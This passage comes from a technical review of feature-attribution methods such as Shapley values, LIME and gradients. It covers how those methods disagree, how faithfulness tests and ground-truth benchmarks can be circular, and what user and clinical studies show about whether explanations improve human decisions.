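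Sundararajan and Najmi's claim that conditional values violate linearity depends on the same effect. They explain two models using one feature each, then explain the sum of the models using both features. The attributions for the two models don't sum to the attributions for the combined model, but they do if we use both features in all three explanations.

Part of the critique applies even when the features are independent and the value functions agree. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies features whose averages are all zero. The whole output is a single interaction. Shapley values split it equally among the features, even if one input is 100 and another is 0.01. They also question the comparison with the average prediction, which the model may not give for any real case. They conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of importance.

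Chen and colleagues reply that the two versions are not a flaw, because each answers a question people have. This addresses the claim that the two can't be reconciled, but not the specific faults of each. An applicant who wants an explanation true to the model still gets one based partly on impossible applicants, and a biologist who wants one true to the data still gets different numbers after adding a redundant gene.

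Another response is to report separately the part of each attribution that comes from the model and the part that comes from dependence between features. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes this separation. In the worked case, the interventional values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and subtracting them from the conditional values leaves −0.45 and +0.45. Together, the two sets of numbers show readers that x₂ got its credit through the correlation.

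Chen and colleagues also hope that researchers can rewrite models in terms of independent underlying factors, for which the two versions agree. But in the worked case, we can choose those factors in more than one way. We can treat x₁ as one factor and the part of x₂ that x₁ doesn't predict as the other, in which case x₁ gets all the credit. Or we can start with x₂ and use the part of x₁ that x₂ doesn't predict, in which case x₂ gets 0.9 and the other factor gets 0.1. The factors in each pair are independent of each other, so we can't use the correlation to choose between the pairs.

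### Adding causal knowledge

Knowing which feature causes the other could settle that. For this purpose, Frye and colleagues introduced asymmetric Shapley values, which keep the conditional value function but average only over orderings in which known causes come before their effects. If x₂ causes x₁, then x₂ always comes first and gets 0.9, and x₁ gets the remaining 0.1. The user doesn't need a full causal graph, since any pair whose order is unknown can appear in either order.

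In the census model, age, sex, native country and race were placed before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for roughly 3 per cent of the model's accuracy. It gained credit because it helps to predict later features such as occupation and working hours. Moving a feature to the front cannot reduce its share of the accuracy here, so the finding is how much the share for sex increased.

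Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change the value function instead of the orderings:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The do-operator, from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, represents setting the features in S to their values from outside rather than observing them. Janzing and colleagues apply it to the numbers entered into the algorithm, so the other inputs stay as they were. Heskes and colleagues apply it to the features in the world, where changing a cause also changes its effects. Only the first approach is called "interventional", although both involve an intervention.

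Heskes and colleagues compare four causal structures that produce the same correlation. Applied to the worked case, they give these attributions for x₁ and x₂:

| Source of the correlation | Interventional | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ causes x₁ | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| x₁ causes x₂ | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
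| A hidden cause affects both | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 1 and 0 |
| Each affects the other | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.55 and 0.45 |

Only the causal version gives x₂ credit exactly when changing x₂ in the world would change the prediction. If the two features share a hidden cause, changing x₂ would not change the prediction, but the asymmetric version still gives x₂ 0.45 because neither feature comes first. Heskes and colleagues also split each value into a direct effect and an indirect effect through other features. All the credit for x₂ in this table is indirect.

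They argue that people expect explanations to include such effects. In their example, a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature for two days, one in autumn and one in winter, both at 13 degrees. The interventional values are the same for both predictions, although 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter.

When x₂ causes x₁, the asymmetric and causal versions differ in how much credit they give x₂. Heskes and colleagues think either version may be appropriate, depending on the context, but they identify a weakness in the asymmetric one. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets 1/4. If the user declares that the first feature precedes the second, their asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, even if the first has no effect on the second.

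Both methods depend on causal knowledge from outside the model. The asymmetric version requires at least a partial order of causes. The causal version also requires knowing whether features without an order share a hidden cause or influence each other, although Heskes and colleagues provide a way to compute this version from partial information. Attributions based on a wrong assumption still add up to the prediction, so checking completeness won't reveal the error. Sarpong and Commey note that the assumptions needed for an attribution to be causal are rarely stated and even more rarely true.

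### What would settle the choice

It makes sense to compute the interventional and conditional values first and see whether they would lead to different decisions. If they would, the user can often check the claim that matters to the decision without relying on either value. Suppose the model in the worked example is a lender's score that uses income, x₁, but not years of education, x₂.

An applicant may suspect that the lender lowered her score because of her education. Changing that entry and running the model again leaves the score unchanged, which supports the interventional value of zero. If the model did use education, the edited application would also need to be realistic. Otherwise, the test would evaluate the model on an unrealistic input, as the interventional value function can.

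A regulator may want to know whether the score stands in for education. They can test this by measuring how well education predicts the score among applicants who weren't used to fit that prediction. Here it would predict the score very well, so the conditional value of 0.45 is a useful warning even though the lender never reads education. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a plain correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

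A student deciding whether to stay in education needs to know whether another year would raise her income, and with it her score. The answer depends on which row of the causal table is true. All four rows fit the same model and the same data, so she needs outside evidence, such as a study that compares people who got an extra year of schooling by chance with similar people who didn't.

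## Whether tests and human studies can choose between methods

Several attribution methods are defensible in theory, and the choice between them matters because they often give different results. Experiments might still favour one of them, either by checking attributions against the model or by measuring which ones help people.

### How much the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought attribution sizes weren't comparable across methods, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs. One data scientist described a loan denial in which bankruptcy contributed positively in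 one explanation and negatively in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Four use only each method's top features. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two methods have in common, and stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two compare how two methods order any chosen set of features, using either a rank correlation or the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. They applied the measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

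| Data | Features | Example of the results |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 4,937 criminal defendants | 7 | For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several defendants |
| German Credit, 1,000 loan applicants | 20 | Generally stronger disagreement than on COMPAS |
| AG News, 127,600 sentences | Words | Most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10 per cent of the top 11 words |
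| PASCAL VOC, 1,449 photographs | Super-pixels or pixels | Rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP on super-pixels, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on pixels |

These figures mean little unless compared with chance. On COMPAS, the team compared the top five of seven features, and two random lists of five would share 71 per cent of their entries on average. In the news sentences, of about 44 words on average, two random orderings would give the same rank to only about 2 per cent of the top words. Feature agreement therefore makes methods look similar on tables with few features, while rank agreement makes them look very different on text.

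Sampling error isn't the main cause of the disagreement. The team ran Kernel SHAP on all 128 coalitions for COMPAS and increased the number of samples for the other sampling methods until the attributions stopped changing much. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Han and colleagues found the same split between slopes and slopes multiplied by the input.

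*GRANITE* (2026) defines disagreement by differences in what the methods compute. Two explanations of the same kind disagree only if they differ in how they fill in absent features or treat interactions.

Changes within one method can matter as much as a change of method. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how the attribution for age changes when the numerical features are divided into ranges. As a control, it repeated each explanation on unchanged inputs with different random seeds. Kernel SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than its sampling noise in all six conditions, but LIME's did in only two. Without the control, a reader could have mistaken LIME's noise for an effect in the other four. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8 per cent of cases, while the SHAP attribution changed materially in a large majority.

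Explanations can also disagree because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) keeps SHAP fixed and compares accurate models that make the same predictions but rely on different features. As with retrained models, the SHAP explanation may be correct for each one.

Agreement between methods does not show that an explanation is right either. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which examines models that detect floods in radar images, points out that methods can agree strongly and all be wrong. For example, two methods that both replace absent pixels with black will make the same mistake if the model classifies black as water.

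### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study with 25 people from universities and companies. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions on COMPAS and, if the two explanations in a pair disagreed, said which one to rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in only 7.0 per cent.

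About a third of the reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was. One participant thought integrated gradients was more rigorous than SmoothGrad "based on the paper and axioms". Another third were based on intuition about which features should matter, and 23 per cent were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. These reasons are little evidence of whether either explanation was correct. Kernel SHAP and gradient × input even give identical attributions for a linear model with a baseline of zero.

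Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve the disagreement, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's widely quoted figure of 86 per cent refers to the 12 of these 14 people who used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do.

### Tests that remove features

There are many ways to measure faithfulness. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications on automatic tests of explanations and sorted the tests into 41 groups. It distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. If a heat map for a photo of a bird highlights the background, people can't tell by looking at it whether the method failed or correctly showed that the model relies on the background.

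Deletion and insertion are among the most popular tests. In a deletion test, researchers remove features one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, and run the model after each removal. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds the features back in the same order, so a larger area is better. *EvalAttAI* (2023) notes that the two tests appear to contradict each other, since methods that do well on one do badly on the other.

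Both tests require replacement values for the removed features, and the choice of values can decide which method wins. The model 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 8 at the input (1, 5). Its gradients are 3 and 1, so ranking by gradient puts x₁ first. Gradient × input gives 3 and 5, which puts x₂ first.

If the test replaces features with zero, removing x₁ lowers the output from 8 to 5 and removing x₂ lowers it to 3, so gradient × input scores better. If a test on the same model and input instead adds a fixed amount of noise to the feature each method ranks first, and rewards large changes in the output, the plain gradient scores better, because noise in x₁ changes the output three times as much as noise in x₂.

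In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a general version for linear models. When the test replaces removed features with zeros, the methods that score best are gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, which runs the model on many randomly masked copies of the input. When the test uses uniform noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad score best. This is circular, because the methods that score best are those based on the same kind of removal as the test.

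The problem also occurs in deep networks. When Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 methods on the image classifier ResNet-50, the deletion ranking depended heavily on the replacement. The insertion ranking was more stable, but for a bad reason. About 80 per cent of the score came from images unlike anything the network normally sees, so methods score well mainly by quickly restoring a recognisable image.

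They also found a trade-off among existing replacements. Those that removed more information produced stranger images, and the network often confidently recognised a class in an image containing only the replacement. Their alternative is an artificial image that produces zeros in the network's penultimate layer. It improves the trade-off, but a method that used the same image to represent absent features would presumably gain an advantage in turn.

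*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes the same circularity in language models. Value Zeroing scores tokens by zeroing them and measuring the change in the predicted probability, so in theory it should be the best possible method on any test that measures the same change. The paper therefore measures how often the predicted class flips, which may weaken that advantage.

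Even the theoretical claim needs a qualification. If either of two words is enough to keep a prediction, zeroing them one at a time doesn't change it, so both score zero. Deleting both would change the prediction, and a method that accounts for interactions could rank them higher.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a method that directly optimises two test measures, the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. This may be useful to someone who wants the features whose removal changes the output fastest. But because the method optimises these measures, doing well on them is no longer independent evidence that its attributions are faithful. The paper partly addresses this by using two kinds of perturbation and several other tests, including one that finds the smallest change that alters the predicted class.

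### Retraining the model and randomising its weights

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to deal with unfamiliar inputs. It removes the top-ranked features from the data and trains a new model on what remains. Since the new model learns from inputs with those features missing, a fall in accuracy should reflect the loss of useful information rather than the unfamiliarity of the inputs. According to *Position* (2026), many popular methods did no better on ROAR than random rankings of features, and the order of the methods varied between data sets.

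Because ROAR retrains the model after removing features, it no longer tests the original model. Suppose a lender's data record income twice, in dollars and in euros, and its model uses only the dollar column. A faithful attribution ranks the dollar column first. After ROAR removes that column, a new model can use the euro column and predict just as well, so the faithful attribution gets a poor score. ROAR tests whether a ranking finds information that the data contain nowhere else. That is a reasonable goal for choosing which measurements to collect, but not for explaining a decision a particular model has already made.

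Parameter-randomisation checks, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, gradually replace a trained network's weights with random ones and test whether the heat maps change. A related check trains the network on random labels. If a heat map still traces the outline of a dog after the weights have been scrambled, the outline is not evidence of what the network learned, however convincing it looks.

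Sarpong and Commey recommend running such a check for every image attribution method, and they associate failures with methods that alter the backward pass, such as guided backpropagation. The check can expose a bad method, but passing it doesn't show that a method is good. A procedure that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did. Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values can all pass and still produce different attributions.

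### Benchmarks with known answers

A more direct approach is to build a task in which the right attribution is known in advance. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) did this for images, time series and tables in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They started with FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds made of separate parts such as a beak, wings and a tail.

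The image classifier distinguishes 47 kinds of bird using black-and-white silhouettes. The true importance of a part is the change in the classifier's output when that part is removed. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble ones the classifier was trained on. The time-series data represent each silhouette's outline as a sequence of up to 1,251 distances from its centre.

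The tabular data had three features, each with values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. A feature's true importance is the change in the model's output when the feature drops by one step. The team tested nine methods, though not every method on every kind of data. For the similarity scores below, 1 is a perfect match. The ranking score measures how well a method separates relevant pixels from random ones, and a random heat map would score 0.5.

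| Method | Images, similarity | Images, ranking | Time series, similarity | Tables, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | not run | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | not run | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | not run | 0.636 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | not run |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
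| T-SHAP, window version | not run | not run | 0.424 | not run |
| T-SHAP, region version | not run | not run | 0.386 | not run |
| LORE | not run | not run | not run | 0.784 |

T-SHAP is a version of SHAP for time series, and LORE derives its explanations from a simple rule-based model fitted near the input. The best-scoring method changes with the data, and also with the measure on images, where LIME comes last on similarity and first on ranking. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and Kernel SHAP worked on super-pixels, which separate the bird from the background but not its parts from each other. They conclude that no method is reliably accurate, which they see as support for Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem.

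The settings account for some of the differences. On images, LIME used 1,500 samples and Kernel SHAP only 25. On time series, Kernel SHAP treated every time step as a separate feature, although removing one step out of hundreds rarely changes anything.

The known answers are themselves attributions of a particular kind, which is the larger problem. Removing one part of a bird and measuring the change is occlusion. Lowering a feature by 0.01 and measuring the change gives almost exactly the slope times 0.01, so it isn't surprising that plain gradients score 0.980 on tables.

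The formula used to label the tabular data shows how far the benchmark's definition of importance can be from others. It adds three terms, the first of which is 0.5 × sin(πx₁/2) and the second 0.25 × sin(πx₂/2). When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.2, x₁ adds 0.5 to the total compared with a baseline of zero, and x₂ adds only 0.08. These are also their Shapley values. But the first term is flat at x₁ = 1, so lowering x₁ by one step changes almost nothing, and x₂ is about 60 times as important as x₁ by the benchmark's definition.

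This benchmark can therefore show which methods best estimate the effect of a small change to a table, but not whether an explanation should report that effect. A benchmark for network internals has a similar bias when it scores methods by the same interventions that one of them trains on. Known answers are most useful where all reasonable definitions agree. For example, if the baseline is fixed and the model's output does not depend on a feature, a method that gives that feature a large score is wrong.

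### Whether explanations improve decisions

If automated tests can't show which method to choose, studies of users might. In Lundberg and Lee's 2017 study, crowdworkers only divided credit in small invented examples, so their answers don't show whether SHAP helps anyone use a model. Krishna and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, which found that data scientists didn't understand interpretability tools such as SHAP well and couldn't use them effectively to debug models.

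*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment, which compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in absent features. The 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five data sets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case, they decided whether it was a risk and said how confident they were. Each participant saw a random mixture of explanations and some cases with no explanation.

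The researchers used the same chart layout throughout. They also trained a separate network to estimate each version of the Shapley values, so that differences in sampling error wouldn't distort the comparison. None of the eight versions made the analysts more accurate than they were without an explanation, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Standard measures such as sparsity and faithfulness didn't predict which explanations people found clear.

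The machine tests in the same study had no overall winner either. Sparse explanations tended to do better on insertion and worse on stability, while stable ones did better on deletion.

The study could easily have missed a real improvement in accuracy of a few percentage points, since each of the nine conditions had only about 415 reviews if they were equally common. Nor does greater confidence by itself show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong. Testing for that requires counting how often people accept the model's mistakes. Still, the null result on accuracy gives a manager no reason to expect better decisions from adding SHAP charts to a review screen. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software and has little to gain from such a finding.

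Some studies find that explanations help, but the attribution may not be the reason. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive text. LIME heat maps improved their decisions, but so did showing similar examples or highlighting words at random. Without the random condition, readers would have credited the whole improvement to LIME. In a second experiment, on judging sentiment, explanations helped little because they gave people almost no new information.

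A different test measures how well people can predict what the model will do. In the experiments in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants studied an image classifier's decisions, some of them with heat maps, and then predicted its decisions on other images. The first experiment had 242 participants. People given uninformative explanations predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than people given no explanation. This is consistent with the result for random highlights, because a person can get better at spotting a lie without learning anything about the model.

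*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) separates two conditions: an explanation must describe the model correctly, and people must be able to turn that description into correct understanding. Some studies the paper cites found that explanations increase reliance on AI whether or not the AI is right, while others found that they reduce over-reliance. Machine tests can check at most the first condition.

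### Evidence from clinics

Medical studies look more favourable at first. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. Of 34 studies that measured effects on decisions, 23 found that diagnostic performance improved and four found no significant change. In one of the four, emergency physicians kept their original diagnoses after seeing the AI's predictions.

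These counts don't isolate the effect of the explanation. In one study, the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent with AI assistance that included SmoothGrad heat maps, but the AI's prediction alone could have produced much or all of that gain. To measure what the heat maps add, a trial has to show the same prediction with and without them. The review also covers many kinds of explanation. A smaller improvement, from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent, came from showing similar examples, which isn't feature attribution.

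Trust is harder still to interpret, because it should fall when the model is wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, found that 11 of 57 studies reported trust that matched the AI's competence. One of these studies deliberately gave clinicians a mix of correct and incorrect recommendations. Overall, clinicians who saw explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones than clinicians who saw none. This is stronger evidence than a trust rating, although the review also lists the study among three with signs of over-reliance or related biases.

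*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* describes another review, in which explanations could raise trust, lower it or leave it unchanged. Explanations tended to raise trust when they were clear and clinically relevant, and could lower it when they were confusing or poorly suited to the task.

Studies of SHAP itself have often measured opinions:

- In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP increased their trust in a model that detects irregular heartbeats. The paper itself notes that this was expert feedback and not clinical validation.
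- Cardiovascular professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP charts, often because the top features matched their experience. One of them admitted, "I don't know what a SHAP value is."
- In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their schedules. Nurses who looked more often were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.456), but satisfied nurses may simply be more willing to look, and the study didn't check whether they understood the charts.

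A heat map that matches a doctor's expectations is plausible but not necessarily faithful to the model. *Position* cites a benchmark by Saporta and colleagues in which all seven heat-map methods did significantly worse than radiologists on chest X-rays. This is a good reason not to rely on the heat maps to find disease, but it doesn't show that they misdescribe the model, which may itself be using the wrong part of the image.

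### Five choices and ten things to report

Sarpong and Commey respond to disagreement by asking for better reporting, not by naming a winner. Each of the five choices by which they sort methods can change the answer even when the model and the input stay the same:

| Choice | What it settles | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | An unused but correlated feature gets 0 or 0.45 |
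| Reference | What the input is compared with | A feature at its average gets 0 compared with the average, but not compared with zero |
| Path | How features move from the reference to the input | In x₁x₂² at (1, 1), x₁ gets 1/3 or 1/2 |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as near | LIME's attribution for fever changes sign with the kernel width |
| Conservation rule | What a backward pass divides among the inputs | An input that lowers a unit's output gets a negative score or none |

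The table has no separate entry for how a method divides interactions, which *GRANITE* treats as one of the two sources of disagreement. Even with the same value function and reference, fever can still get 5, 1 or −3, depending on how the method divides interactions. The entries for the path and the perturbation distribution cover this only indirectly.

Their checklist has ten items. The first three specify the question, the next four the method and the last three the evidence. For the Shapley explanation of the patient with a fever and a cough, a completed checklist might look like this:

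| Item | What to report | Sickness example |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The model, its training and the output explained | A toy model's sickness score |
| R2 | What counts as a feature and how the display changes the numbers | Two symptoms, with signs kept |
| R3 | The baseline | A patient with neither symptom |
| R4 | The value function or perturbation distribution | A single baseline |
| R5 | The path, coalitions or sampling design | All four coalitions |
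| R6 | Which axioms hold and which don't | Completeness and symmetry hold |
| R7 | Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | None, because the calculation is exact |
| R8 | The result of a sanity check | Not applicable without trained weights |
| R9 | A measure of faithfulness or stability | Removing either symptom raises the score by 3, although each has an attribution of +1 |
| R10 | Known ways in which the method could mislead here | The attributions hide an interaction of −8 |

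With this information, a reader can reproduce the numbers and see why another analyst, who averaged over a population, got −0.5 for each symptom. R9 and R10 would also stop the reader from assuming that the patient would score lower without the fever.

Sarpong and Commey also propose an order for investigating a disagreement. An analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output using the same features, then compares their value functions and baselines, and finally measures each method's approximation error against a run with more samples. The analyst should report that the methods substantively disagree only if all of these match. Many of the comparisons by Krishna and colleagues would stop at an early step, because a gradient and a Shapley value measure different things. Learning this still helps the practitioner, because she can then ask what she wants to know instead of which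 method to trust.

Reporting alone can't determine which method to choose. Two analysts can complete all ten items, use different baselines and reach opposite conclusions about the same loan. Someone who wants a particular answer can also try several settings and report only one in full, unless a reviewer insists on seeing the others. The evidence R9 requires can also be circular. Deletion, insertion and retraining scores all satisfy R9, so a careful author should also state what replaced the removed features in the test and why that replacement suits the question.

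None of the ten items covers whether the people who read an attribution understood it or made better decisions because of it. In the study of fraud analysts, the analysts became more confident but not more accurate, even though the researchers documented the value function behind every chart.
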